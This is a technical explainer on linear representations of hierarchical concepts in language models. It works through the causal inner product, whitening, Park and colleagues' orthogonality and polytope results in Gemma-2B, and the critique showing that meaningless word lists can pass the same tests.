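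The same thing happened in practice with image classifiers, some of which had similar accuracy but dissimilar vectors. It might matter less for language models, because text often has several plausible continuations, which leaves the models far from certain. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance, based on the variance of log probabilities, that guarantees similar vectors when it is small. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure. Roeder and colleagues had already found that separately trained models get closer to being linearly related as the dataset, the network and the amount of training grow.

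Even a perfect match between two models wouldn't show that either has learned the structure of the world. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call agreement between training runs "statistical identifiability" and agreement with the hidden factors behind the data "structural identifiability". The language model results above all concern statistical identifiability, and even if every run arranged birds and fish in the same way, that arrangement could be wrong.

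### The causal inner product

Training doesn't supply an inner product, so Park and colleagues chose a property it should have. They define a causal inner product as one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. For example, English–French and male–female can vary independently, so their directions should be at right angles. The definition is based on an intuition and doesn't guarantee that such an inner product exists.

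Finding one directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts, so they took a shortcut. They assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: if someone picks a token at random and it turns out to be French, this reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. An equivalent method, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, is to whiten the unembedding vectors by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2) and then use the ordinary dot product.

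Suppose the vocabulary is "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (1, 1), so by the ordinary dot product they are 45° apart. The covariance matrix is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and its inverse is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. If we use this inverse to define the inner product, the inner product of the two steps is 0, so they are orthogonal. But the result depends on the vocabulary. If the model splits "reine" into two tokens, so it has no vector of its own, French and male become correlated among the three remaining words, and the angle drops to 60° even though the steps are the same.

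Whitening makes angles independent of the choice of coordinates without assuming anything about concepts. If someone replaces every γ with Aγ, the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ, and the new inner product of Au and Av equals the old inner product of u and v. Shifting the origin makes no difference, because a covariance ignores the mean. Two models with the same probabilities therefore have the same whitened angles, as long as the diversity condition holds. Other methods also have this property, such as weighting each token by how often it occurs in text instead of counting every token once, so reproducibility alone doesn't show that an angle is meaningful.

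Park and colleagues proved some parts of the causal inner product, assumed others and chose the rest. They proved that if a causal inner product exists, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it converts a concept's direction among the unembedding vectors into the matching step for context vectors. With the formula above, it does this by multiplying by Σ⁻¹. They also proved that the assumption about the vocabulary narrows the possible inner products to a family with one free positive number per coordinate.

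They assumed that each concept has an exact direction and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as coordinates, which would be 4,096 concepts in the LLaMA-2 model they tested. The assumption about correlation is easier to check, and it held for the separable concepts they plotted.

Park and colleagues chose to make separable concepts orthogonal, count every token equally and set all the free numbers to 1. They acknowledge having no principle for the last choice. It doesn't affect the angles between the separable concepts that span the space, but it does affect the angles between mixtures of them. Suppose u is the sum of two of these separable concepts and v is their difference. If both free numbers are 1, u and v are orthogonal, but if they are 1 and 4, whitening puts u and v 127° apart. This could matter for hierarchies, because "bird" and "animal" are not causally separable.

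Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, capitalisation and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, although whitened vectors in many dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway. Related concepts formed visible groups. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product also did fairly well, perhaps because of how training starts or proceeds, but it made the contrast between common and rare words look similar to many unrelated concepts. Whitening largely removed this problem. How well the ordinary dot product worked also depended on the model. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it did not capture the meanings of the concepts, while the whitened one still did.

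*When Language Representations Interact* takes values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. But the definition requires separable concepts to be orthogonal while allowing other concepts to be orthogonal too, so values near zero don't show that concepts are separable. In the LLaMA-2 results, for example, English–French and German–Spanish were nearly orthogonal, but they aren't separable, because no word can be both French and Spanish.

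Later studies differ in how they whiten and in how much they find it helps. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into features, extracted nothing coherent from the unembedding vectors without whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tried whitening as part of a method for aligning token vectors across languages, and found no benefit for the main axes of variation in 17 models. It calculates Σ without subtracting the mean and adds a small constant to keep the inverse stable. Both changes reduce the invariance that makes whitening attractive, because the first makes angles depend on the origin and the second makes them depend on the coordinates.

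*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), by the inventors of the causal inner product, argues that no single flat geometry suits softmax. It treats two context vectors as close if they lead to similar predictions, again measured by KL divergence. For a small step, the divergence depends on the variance of the unembedding vectors in the direction of the step, with each token weighted by its current probability. Whitening instead weights all tokens equally for every text, which in the three-token model gives a variance of 0.89 along the animal–plant coordinate and 0.67 along the bird–fish coordinate. With the model's probabilities after "The eggs belonged to the", the figures are 0.21 and 0.75. "Oak" is already very unlikely there, so a further step towards animals changes the prediction little.

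### Inner layers

Park and colleagues don't extend the causal inner product to inner layers, either in the 2023 paper or in their later paper on hierarchies. The argument relies on the model's last step, which takes the dot product of the context vector with each unembedding vector. A hidden state in the middle of the model instead passes through further layers, which aren't linear. If those layers could compute any function, they could undo any invertible transformation of the hidden states, including nonlinear ones, so the training objective wouldn't even determine which points lie on a straight line.

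Real layers are more limited, so how much freedom remains depends on the architecture and on where in the model one looks. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens by taking dot products. The same kind of transformation therefore works there, and multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged. Yao and colleagues discuss a published method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the angles between their keys. This method could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs. This particular transformation doesn't affect the hidden states that pass from layer to layer, so it isn't a reason to avoid measuring angles between those states.

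Nelson and colleagues prove that if two models have the same outputs and their later layers roughly preserve distances, their inner-layer hidden states approximately match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. None of these changes the angles between differences of hidden states. The bound on the error in the match is proportional to √(2L + L²), where L is the largest proportion by which the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. The square root is 0.14 for L = 1% and already 0.46 for L = 10%. They say that L is difficult to measure in real networks.

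Researchers often either take the ordinary dot product of hidden states or first whiten the states using the unembedding vectors. Nguyen and Leng tried both. Their whitened version measures the length of a difference d between two hidden states as √(dᵀΣd). At the last layer, this length is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the changes in score that adding d would cause. This interpretation doesn't hold at earlier layers, because the model transforms d before applying the unembedding vectors.

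Yao and colleagues argue that an angle measured in a trained model is a fact about a single training run. They accept that the model has one particular set of vectors whose angles anyone can measure, which may make all this freedom seem hypothetical. To show that the angle holds beyond that run, researchers would have to train the model again from different random starting points and find the same angle, which they rarely do.

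## Deriving and measuring a geometric prediction for hierarchy

Whitening gives researchers definite angles to measure, but they still need a prediction of which angles a hierarchy should produce. In their 2024 paper on hierarchical concepts, Park and colleagues derive one from a requirement on the model's behaviour and test it on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. Below, g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y and ℓ is the context vector, both after centring and whitening.

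### A stricter definition of a concept's direction

In the 2023 paper, a direction represented a concept if adding it to the context vector made the concept more likely and left every causally separable concept alone. That isn't enough for a hierarchy. Because "bird or fish" is not causally separable from "animal", a direction could make animals more likely, favour birds over fish and still satisfy this definition. The new one rules this out. A vector u represents a concept W if, for every context vector ℓ and every α > 0,

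P(W = 1 | ℓ + αu) > P(W = 1 | ℓ)

P(Z | ℓ + αu) = P(Z | ℓ)

where Z is any concept that is causally separable from W or subordinate to it.

When Z is subordinate, the second line means that steering towards "animal" must not change the probability of a bird given that the next word is either a bird or a fish. This is equivalent to keeping the odds between the two fixed. The overall probability of a bird can't stay the same, because steering towards "animal" should make "owl" more likely. The proofs use the conditional version.

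The requirement is strict because a subordinate concept can be as small as a choice between two words. When researchers steer towards "animal", even the relative odds of "owl" and "owls" must stay the same. The proofs apply the same rule to pairs of words that aren't animals, such as "oak" and "running".

### How a concept gets a length

Suppose a direction u of length 1 meets this definition for "animal". Adding αu to the context vector changes the log odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by αu·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). There are three cases:

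- If both tokens are animal words, the odds must not change, so u·g(y₁) = u·g(y₀).
- If neither token is an animal word, the same equation holds.
- If only y₁ is an animal word, its odds must rise, so u·g(y₁) > u·g(y₀).

All animal words therefore have the same dot product with u, and all other words share a dot product that is lower by b. The origin of the unembedding vectors is arbitrary, so we can shift it until the dot product is 0 for the other words and b for the animal words. In practice, Park and colleagues use the mean of the vocabulary as the origin, so a random word's dot product with u is close to 0.

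A direction on its own has no particular length, so "bird minus animal" would have no definite meaning. The gap b supplies the length. The concept vector v(animal) is the direction u stretched to length b, and similarly for every other concept w. It follows that

v(w)·g(y) / ‖v(w)‖² = 1 if y is one of w's words, and 0 if it isn't

where ‖v(w)‖ is the length of v(w). This ratio, the word's scaled projection, is what the experiments measure.

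The three-token model satisfies the condition exactly. After a change of coordinates and origin that preserves its probabilities, "owl" is at (1, 0), "trout" is at (0, 1), "oak" is at (0, 0), and the context vector is (2.5, 1.5).

| Concept | Concept vector | Ratio for "owl" | Ratio for "trout" | Ratio for "oak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bird | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
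| fish | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For "animal" and "owl", the dot product is 0.5 and the squared length of the concept vector is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the ratio is 1. Subtraction now gives sensible results too. The difference v(bird) − v(fish) is (1, −1), and adding it to the context vector raises the score of "owl", lowers the score of "trout" and leaves the score of "oak" unchanged.

In a real model such as Gemma-2B, v(animal) has only 2,048 coordinates with which to satisfy about 256,000 equations, one for each token. So Park and colleagues expect the ratios only to cluster around 1 for animal words and around 0 for the rest, with a spread much smaller than the gap between the two clusters.

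### Why the step from parent to child should be orthogonal to the parent

The paper's central prediction is

v(animal)·(v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

In other words, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it. The proof has four steps:

1. The dot product of v(bird) − v(animal) with a token can take only three values. It is b(bird)² − b(animal)² for birds, −b(animal)² for other animals and 0 for everything else.
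2. Adding this vector to the context vector therefore favours birds over other animals, without changing the odds between two birds or between two other animals. So it represents the contrast between birds and other animals.
3. Both sides of that contrast are animals, so the contrast is subordinate to "animal".
4. Steering towards "animal" must leave subordinate contrasts alone, so under the causal inner product the two vectors are orthogonal.

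In the three-token model, v(bird) − v(animal) is (0.5, −0.5), and its dot product with v(animal) is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

Several other predictions follow. If the steps to "bird" and to "mammal" are both orthogonal to v(animal), so is the difference between them, v(bird) − v(mammal). That difference should also be orthogonal to v(animal) − v(plant). Successive steps down a chain, such as organism to animal and animal to bird, should be orthogonal to each other. Each child's vector is its parent's plus an orthogonal step, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is longer than its parent's. In the three-token model, "bird" has length 1 and "animal" has length 0.71.

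The fourth step of the proof is the least secure. The definition makes v(animal) orthogonal to differences between animal words, such as g(owl) − g(trout). The theorem is about a difference between concept vectors, which researchers add to the context vector. For a concept with word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", the causal inner product converts one kind of difference into the other. The contrast between birds and other animals has no such pairs, so the proof assumes that the conversion still works.

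Whitening doesn't guarantee that it does. If we whiten the three-token model, each concept still has an exact vector, but the cosine between v(animal) and v(bird) − v(animal) is −0.5 instead of 0. We can calculate the size of this error for any exact concept vectors, because whitening makes dot products match covariances across the vocabulary. If the parent covers a share p of the vocabulary and the child a share q, the step from parent to child has a component along the parent's vector of

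−(p − q) / (1 − q)

times the parent's length. In the three-token model, p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, which gives −0.5. For a parent with 1% of the vocabulary and a child with 0.2%, it is only −0.008. So whitening works well for concepts that cover a small part of a large vocabulary.

That calculation does not depend on what the words mean. Any list of words and any shorter list taken from it would give nearly the same right angle, as long as both had exact concept vectors. Having such vectors at all is the difficult condition for a model to meet, so the projections are the main empirical test.

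### Categories as polytopes

A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, has one concept vector for each value. Park and colleagues represent the category by the convex hull of these vectors, a polytope with the vectors as its corners. This is a triangle for three values and usually a tetrahedron for four. According to the orthogonality result, the triangle for mammals, birds and fish should be at right angles to v(animal). The hierarchy then splits into separate sets of dimensions, one for the choice between plants and animals and another for the choice between kinds of animal.

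Any list of concepts has a polytope, even {dog, sandwich, running}, so finding one is not evidence of conceptual structure. Park and colleagues prove a narrower result: if the model can set the categories' probabilities freely, the corners form a simplex. For three categories, this means the corners don't lie on a single line. If the corners for mammal, bird and fish did, no step along that line could make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. But three random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on a line either. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique of this work, reports that the polytopes and the right angles appear "practically everywhere".

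A more informative prediction is that if we project the whole vocabulary onto the plane of the triangle, the mammal words should all land on one point, the bird words on another and the fish words on a third. In Gemma-2B, the words gather in separate groups near the corners. Park and colleagues took these words from ChatGPT and checked them by hand, because the categories that WordNet lists under "animal" include unfamiliar ones such as "chordate". They also plotted the same words they had used to estimate the corners, so some of the neatness may come from the fitting.

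### Estimating a concept vector from words

For the main tests, Park and colleagues used their 593 noun and 364 verb synsets from WordNet. They used only tokens that begin with a space, which is the form a whole word has mid-sentence. If a synset had a single child, they merged the two. If a synset had several parents, they picked one when calculating the step from parent to child.

The simplest estimate of v(animal) is the average of the vectors of the animal words. Park and colleagues tried this and found that the projections of individual words varied a lot. They switched to a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find a direction that separates groups. Let μ be the average of the concept's word vectors and C their covariance matrix. The estimate is

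u = C⁺μ / ‖C⁺μ‖

v(w) = (u·μ) u

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when C can't be inverted. The first line gives the direction and the second gives it a length, the average projection of the concept's words.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe this as choosing the direction u that maximises

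(u·μ)² / (uᵀCu)

The numerator is large if the concept's words lie far from the origin on average, and the denominator is small if they lie close together. The theory requires both. Suppose the average μ is (1, 1), and the words have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, with no correlation. Then C⁺μ is (1, 4), which gives more weight to the second coordinate because the words vary less there. The ratio reaches its maximum of 5 in this direction, compared with 3.2 in the direction of μ.

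Words outside the concept affect the estimate only through the centring and whitening. Nothing in the formula for "bird" pushes the projections of mammals or fish towards 0, although the theory requires them to be 0.

The smallest concepts also have too few words for a reliable covariance matrix. With 35 training words, the vectors can vary in at most 34 directions, so the sample covariance has no variance in the remaining 2,014. Park and colleagues therefore use the Ledoit–Wolf method, which blends the sample covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. If the second matrix dominates, v(w) approaches the plain average of the word vectors. Nava and Wyart point out that the two are identical when the variance is the same in every direction, and Park and colleagues describe their estimates as similar to averages. For a small concept, then, v(w) may be close to the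 mean of its word vectors.

### Projections of held-out words

With 2,048 coordinates and a few dozen words, an estimator can find a direction that fits those words even if they have nothing in common. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each concept's vector from a random 70% of its words, then calculated the ratio v(w)·g(y) / ‖v(w)‖² for the other 30% and for random words from the vocabulary.

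For most noun synsets in Gemma-2B, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens and repeated the procedure, the held-out average also fell to about 0. So the words under a WordNet concept share a direction that the estimator can find from only some of them. This is good evidence that membership in many concepts can be read from the unembedding vectors.

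It is weaker evidence for the theory's exact claim. The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split can put "owl" among the training words and "owls" among the held-out ones. If the two have similar vectors, "owls" will score well even if the vector for "bird" doesn't extend to new species. The shuffled control can't reveal this problem because shuffling also removes the similarity between "owl" and "owls". Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would reveal it.

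Comparing against random words also limits the test, because random tokens are rarely animal names. If the estimated vector for "bird" captured only "animal", held-out birds would still score about 1 and random words about 0, so the test would count it as a success. The theory also requires words for mammals and fish to score 0 on "bird", and comparing birds with these neighbouring categories would test that directly.

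### Similarity and distance in WordNet

Park and colleagues next drew one heat map of the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of noun concepts and another of the pairs' path-based WordNet similarity, 1 / (1 + distance). The two maps look alike, with high similarity between parents and children and between siblings such as "bird" and "mammal". The paper relies on this visual comparison and gives no correlation between the maps, so it is hard to say how closely they match or whether another model would match better.

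Some of the similarity comes from overlapping word lists. Every bird word also counts as an animal word, so the estimates for "bird" and "animal" share part of their data, and they stayed similar even after the vectors were shuffled. Sibling concepts mostly have different words, and their similarity disappeared after shuffling, which makes it the more interesting part of the match.

Park and colleagues attribute the similarity between sibling vectors to a shared component. If v(bird) and v(mammal) each consist of v(animal) plus a step orthogonal to it, then v(animal) should make them similar. But the two steps can point in opposing directions and cancel the shared component's contribution to the dot product. In the three-token model, v(bird) and v(fish) share (0.5, 0.5), which contributes 0.5 to their dot product. Their steps are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which contribute −0.5. The dot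 product is therefore 0, so the siblings are orthogonal even though every theorem in the paper holds.

Whitened vectors behave in much the same way. If two concepts share no words and both have exact concept vectors, the covariance argument gives those vectors a slightly negative cosine. A clearly positive cosine between "bird" and "mammal" therefore shows that at least one of the estimated vectors isn't exact. The likely reason is that the vector for "bird" also responds to mammals, which the estimator doesn't prevent. The heat maps support the looser claim that related concepts have similar vectors, but they are evidence against the strict claim that each concept can be steered without affecting its siblings.

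Cosine similarity also can't distinguish a parent from its child, because swapping the two vectors gives the same number. Gangloff (2026) shows why this matters in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. For mathematical concepts such as groups and rings, vectors calculated from the hidden states of whole texts reflected how close two concepts were, but not which included the other.

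The orthogonality prediction distinguishes parent from child. In Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues measured cosines close to 0 between a parent's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own, although how strongly this supports the prediction depends on the controls. Gangloff applied the same estimator to the mathematical concepts and did not find the right angles. That setting differs somewhat from the one in the original theory, which covers single tokens at the last layer.

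The results for Gemma's verb hierarchy and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, were broadly similar to those for Gemma's nouns.

### Steering after the last layer

The definition describes the effect of adding a vector to the context vector, so Park and colleagues also run a steering experiment. They take the difference between two parent concepts, such as v(animal) − v(plant), normalise it, add it to the context vector and measure how much the log odds between pairs of words change. The theory predicts a large change when the pair is a plant and an animal, and none when it is a mammal and a reptile. The figures below are means and standard deviations over all the word pairs in Gemma-2B.

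| Steering direction | Change for the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change for the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in the log odds multiplies the odds of an animal against a plant by about 170. On average, the odds of a reptile against a mammal barely change. However, the definition allows no change for any individual pair, and a change of one standard deviation, 1.22, multiplies or divides a pair's odds by more than 3.

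Across the whole vocabulary, the projections of whitened vectors onto any direction have a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two randomly picked tokens has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The figure of 1.22 for mammals and reptiles is only a little smaller, so these words vary nearly as much along the direction from plant to animal as tokens in general do. They are far from the plants, but they don't all have the same value. Park and colleagues also used all the words to estimate these vectors, so the table doesn't show how steering would affect words left out of the fitting.

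The experiment sounds like a causal test of the model, but the vector goes in after the last layer, when only the scores remain to be calculated. If s is the steering vector, the change in the log odds of y₁ against y₀ is

(ℓ + s)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) − ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = s·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The context vector cancels out, so the change is the same in every context, as Park and colleagues note. In the three-token model, adding v(animal) raises the log odds of "owl" against "oak" by 0.5, whether the preceding text is about eggs or furniture.

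The table therefore describes only the geometry of the unembedding vectors. The large changes for the parent contrasts mean that plant words and animal words have different projections, and the small average changes for the child contrasts mean that mammals and reptiles have similar ones. Anyone could calculate the table, the held-out projections and the heat maps from the unembedding vectors alone, without running the model on any text. Replacing all the layers that compute the context vector with random ones, while keeping the unembedding vectors, would make the model produce nonsense but would not change any of these results.

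## Controls: would the test also pass on meaningless categories?

In Gemma-2B, the step from a parent concept to its child is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector, as Park and colleagues predicted. This is evidence of conceptual structure only if word lists that don't form concepts give a different result. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and three colleagues found that such lists give much the same result. Their critique, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, published in the blog track of the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, calls the right angles and the polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". After an early version appeared online, Park and colleagues added several controls to their paper. Some of these are less informative than they look, because meaningless lists would produce the same numbers.

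### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran the published code with its original settings and changed only what went into it.

They first replaced the animal words with ChatGPT-generated words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected the two vectors to point in roughly opposite directions, but in their plots the vectors looked orthogonal.

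The next control used five nonsense categories of about 100 words each. One included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "submarine", and another included "sandwich", "plank", "rainbow" and "monocle". These categories also produced right angles, and the words in each category clustered around their own corner of a polytope, as the words for mammals, birds and fish had.

Finally, they went back to the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, like those in an untrained model. Right angles and polytopes appeared again, although random vectors contain no information about animals.

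ChatGPT had picked mostly concrete nouns for the nonsense categories, so they weren't entirely random. A reader who drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary still found polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

Like the animal plots, these show the same words that went into the concept vectors, which is enough to produce neat clusters. Suppose a category consists of 100 words whose vectors point in random directions in 2,048 dimensions, and its concept vector is their average. Each word makes up a hundredth of that average, so its vector overlaps slightly with the concept vector. After scaling, this overlap gives the 100 words an average projection of 1, while all other words average 0, both with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Only about 1% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, so a plot shows two separate clusters even though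 the 100 words have nothing in common. If we leave a word out of the average, its score drops to around 0, so testing on held-out words can expose a meaningless category.

The distance of the corners from the centre is more informative than the existence of a polytope. Whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions are typically about 45 long, and the average of 100 unrelated ones is about 4.5 long. If the vectors instead have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, their average is about 15 long. This would explain why randomly drawn tokens gave smaller polytopes than animals did.

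### Near-orthogonality in high dimensions

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. A random vector of length 1 in n dimensions has coordinates of roughly 1/√n in size. The cosine between two such vectors is the sum of the n products of their matching coordinates. Each product is roughly 1/n in size and has a random sign, so most of the sum cancels, and the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The standard deviation is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred and 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048. If all 593 noun concepts had random vectors, the largest cosine between any two would be only about 0.1.

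Trained vectors aren't random, but whitening makes them resemble random vectors in this respect. In any model, trained or untrained, the average squared dot product of whitened vectors across all pairs of tokens is n, and so is their average squared length. If the vectors are equally long, a typical cosine is therefore 1/√n, the same as for random directions, and no arrangement of so many equally long vectors could make it smaller. A group such as the bird words can still have large cosines with each other, because its pairs are a tiny fraction of the total.

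Near-right angles between concepts can also arise because the vectors' lengths are constrained. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that a probe uses to read it. If these vectors can have any length, two features can have almost parallel representations and still be readable separately. But if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, the features must be nearly orthogonal. This holds whatever the features mean, so a near-right angle between "bird" and "sandwich" isn't evidence that a model treats the two as unrelated.

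However, near-orthogonality doesn't explain the specific right angle that Park and colleagues predicted, because the parent's vector appears on both sides of the comparison:

v(animal)·(v(bird) − v(animal)) = v(animal)·v(bird) − ‖v(animal)‖²

If v(animal) and v(bird) are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between v(animal) and v(bird) − v(animal) is −0.71, an angle of 135°. A right angle requires v(animal)·v(bird) to equal the squared length of v(animal). Random directions don't meet this condition by themselves, but they do when the two concepts share words.

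### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only six tokens, a to f, and at least six coordinates. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal. (Subtracting the mean first leaves them slightly off, but this doesn't affect the argument.) They invent a hierarchy for the tokens:

```
token
├── blegg
│   ├── lant   (a)
│   ├── nant   (b)
│   └── blip   (c)
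└── rube       (d, e, f)
```

Let each token's vector have length 1, and let each concept vector be the average of its tokens' vectors. Then v(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3 and v(lant) = a, and we can check the prediction for a parent and its child:

v(blegg)·v(lant) = 1/3

v(blegg)·v(blegg) = 3/9 = 1/3

v(blegg)·(v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The right angle is exact, although "blegg" and "lant" mean nothing and the model's training played no part in the calculation.

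In their online post, Golechha and colleagues write v(blegg) as the sum a + b + c instead of the average. With the sum, the last line becomes 1 − 3 = −2, not the 0 they report. The sum has the right direction but is three times too long, so the scaled projection of token a onto it is 1/3 instead of the 1 that the theory requires. The average has the correct length, so their conclusion stands. Their other examples, such as the right angle between v(blegg) and v(lant) − v(nant), hold with either vector.

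The same thing happens with lists of any size, as long as the parent's list includes every word in the child's. Suppose the parent has 20 words with orthogonal vectors of length 1. Each word has a dot product of 1/20 with the parent's average, so the child's average does too. The squared length of the parent's average is also 1/20, so the difference between the dot product and the squared length is 0.

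Gemma-2B has far more tokens than coordinates, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues expect made-up hierarchies to satisfy the prediction in such a model up to an error of about 1/√n. They suggest counting a result as evidence only if the cosine is clearly smaller than that. But even a stricter threshold wouldn't be enough, because meaningless lists can meet it by sharing words, as the bleggs do with a cosine of exactly 0.

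Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared when they centred Gemma's unembedding vectors without whitening them. They take this as support for the causal inner product, which their theory requires, but it is also compatible with the critique. Without whitening, a few directions can dominate the vectors. Unrelated words are then more likely to have large dot products, and sharing words no longer guarantees an angle close to 90°.

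### The sadness–joy plot and the first baselines

One of the paper's authors replied to the critique online, starting with the plot of sadness and joy, which shows words in the plane containing the vectors for "sadness" and "emotion". Golechha and colleagues had not estimated a vector for "joy", so the plot couldn't show the angle between joy and sadness. When the author estimated both vectors from their word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between v(sadness) and v(sadness) − v(joy) was 0.68, an angle of about 47°, so those two vectors weren't orthogonal either.

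A cosine of 0.22 is ten times the typical value for random directions, so the directions for joy and sadness are noticeably similar. This makes sense, since opposites usually have a lot in common and a text about feelings can make both "joy" and "sad" more likely. Sadness is also a kind of emotion, so the theory predicts a right angle between v(emotion) and the step from "emotion" to "sadness". The emotion words are therefore a poor example of something that should fail the test.

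The critics still worried that if the vectors for joy and sadness aren't opposites, a researcher can't expect pushing a model away from sadness to push it towards joy.

Park and colleagues agreed that their original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and they added new ones. The first replaces each concept's parent with a randomly selected concept. The cosine between this random "parent" and the step from it to the child is far from 0, so the two are not close to perpendicular. Park and colleagues conclude that the original right angles are not merely a by-product of high-dimensional geometry.

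The baseline shows that some pairs of concepts fail the test. But it can't distinguish real concepts from meaningless ones, because two meaningless lists with no words in common would also give a clearly negative cosine (−0.71 if their vectors are equally long). For example, if we take "rube" as the parent of "lant" in the six-token model, the dot product of v(rube) with v(lant) − v(rube) is 0 − 1/3, and the cosine is −0.5. Like a WordNet concept, "lant" passes with the right parent and fails with the wrong one, even though both parents are nonsense.

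The next baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens but leaves the word lists unchanged. After shuffling, the list for "mammal" might contain the vectors of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", while the list for "animal" contains those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The cosines between a parent vector and the step to its child remain close to 0. So when researchers estimate the vectors from complete word lists, this right angle is not evidence of semantic structure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and derive it in an appendix, using essentially the blegg argument for random vectors.

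### Independent samples of words

To remove the effect of set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from a random 70% of its words, chosen separately for each concept, so some of the words used for "bird" were missing from those used for "animal". The cosine then fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with Gemma's original vectors. They found a similar difference for successive steps down a chain. They conclude that the right angles in the original vectors reflect semantic structure, and note that a cosine of −0.2 is substantial in such a high-dimensional space.

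This is the most informative of the new baselines because the real and shuffled vectors behave differently. The following calculation helps interpret that difference by showing where the −0.2 comes from. It appears in neither the paper nor the critique, and it uses plain averages as concept vectors, which the paper describes as similar to its own estimates.

Suppose all token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, so no group of words has anything in common. A parent has 20 words, and its child has 10 of them. With independent 70% samples, we estimate the parent's vector from 14 words and the child's from 7.

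1. The parent's vector is the average of 14 orthogonal vectors, so its squared length is 1/14 = 0.0714.
2. On average, 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. Each of these has a dot product of 1/14 with the parent's vector, and the others have a dot product of 0. The dot product of the two concept vectors is therefore 0.7 × 1/14 = 0.0500.
3. The dot product of the parent's vector with the step to the child is 0.0500 − 0.0714 = −0.0214.
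4. The squared length of the step is 1/7 + 1/14 − 2 × 0.0500 = 0.1143. The parent's vector has length 0.267 and the step has length 0.338, so the cosine is −0.0214 / (0.267 × 0.338) = −0.24.

The same method gives the values that the other baselines would have for meaningless lists:

| Word lists for parent and child | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Child inside parent, all words used | 0 |
| Child inside parent, independent 70% samples | −0.24 |
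| No words in common | −0.58 |

For a parent with r times as many words as its child, and samples that keep a fraction f of each list, the cosine is

−(1 − f) / √(r + 1 − 2f)

A parent with about 2.7 times as many words as its child would give a cosine of −0.2 at f = 0.7, while a parent with ten times as many would give −0.10. Successive steps down a chain of 40, 20 and 10 words would give −0.27. Sampling the lists separately should therefore produce negative cosines like those in the shuffled control.

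In the original vectors, the cosine between the parent's vector and the step to the child stays close to 0, probably because words under the same concept have similar vectors. Suppose the parent's 20 words have a cosine of 0.3 with each other instead of 0. The average of any sample then points largely in the direction that the words share, so it matters less which words the sample includes. The cosine between the parent's vector and the step to the child moves from −0.24 to −0.09. With 200 words in the parent and 100 in the child, it is −0.03.

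This calculation treats all the parent's words alike, so the child could be any half of them, whether or not they form a meaningful category. If the parent is "animal", a random half of the animal words would pass, so a cosine near 0 doesn't show that the model separates birds from other animals.

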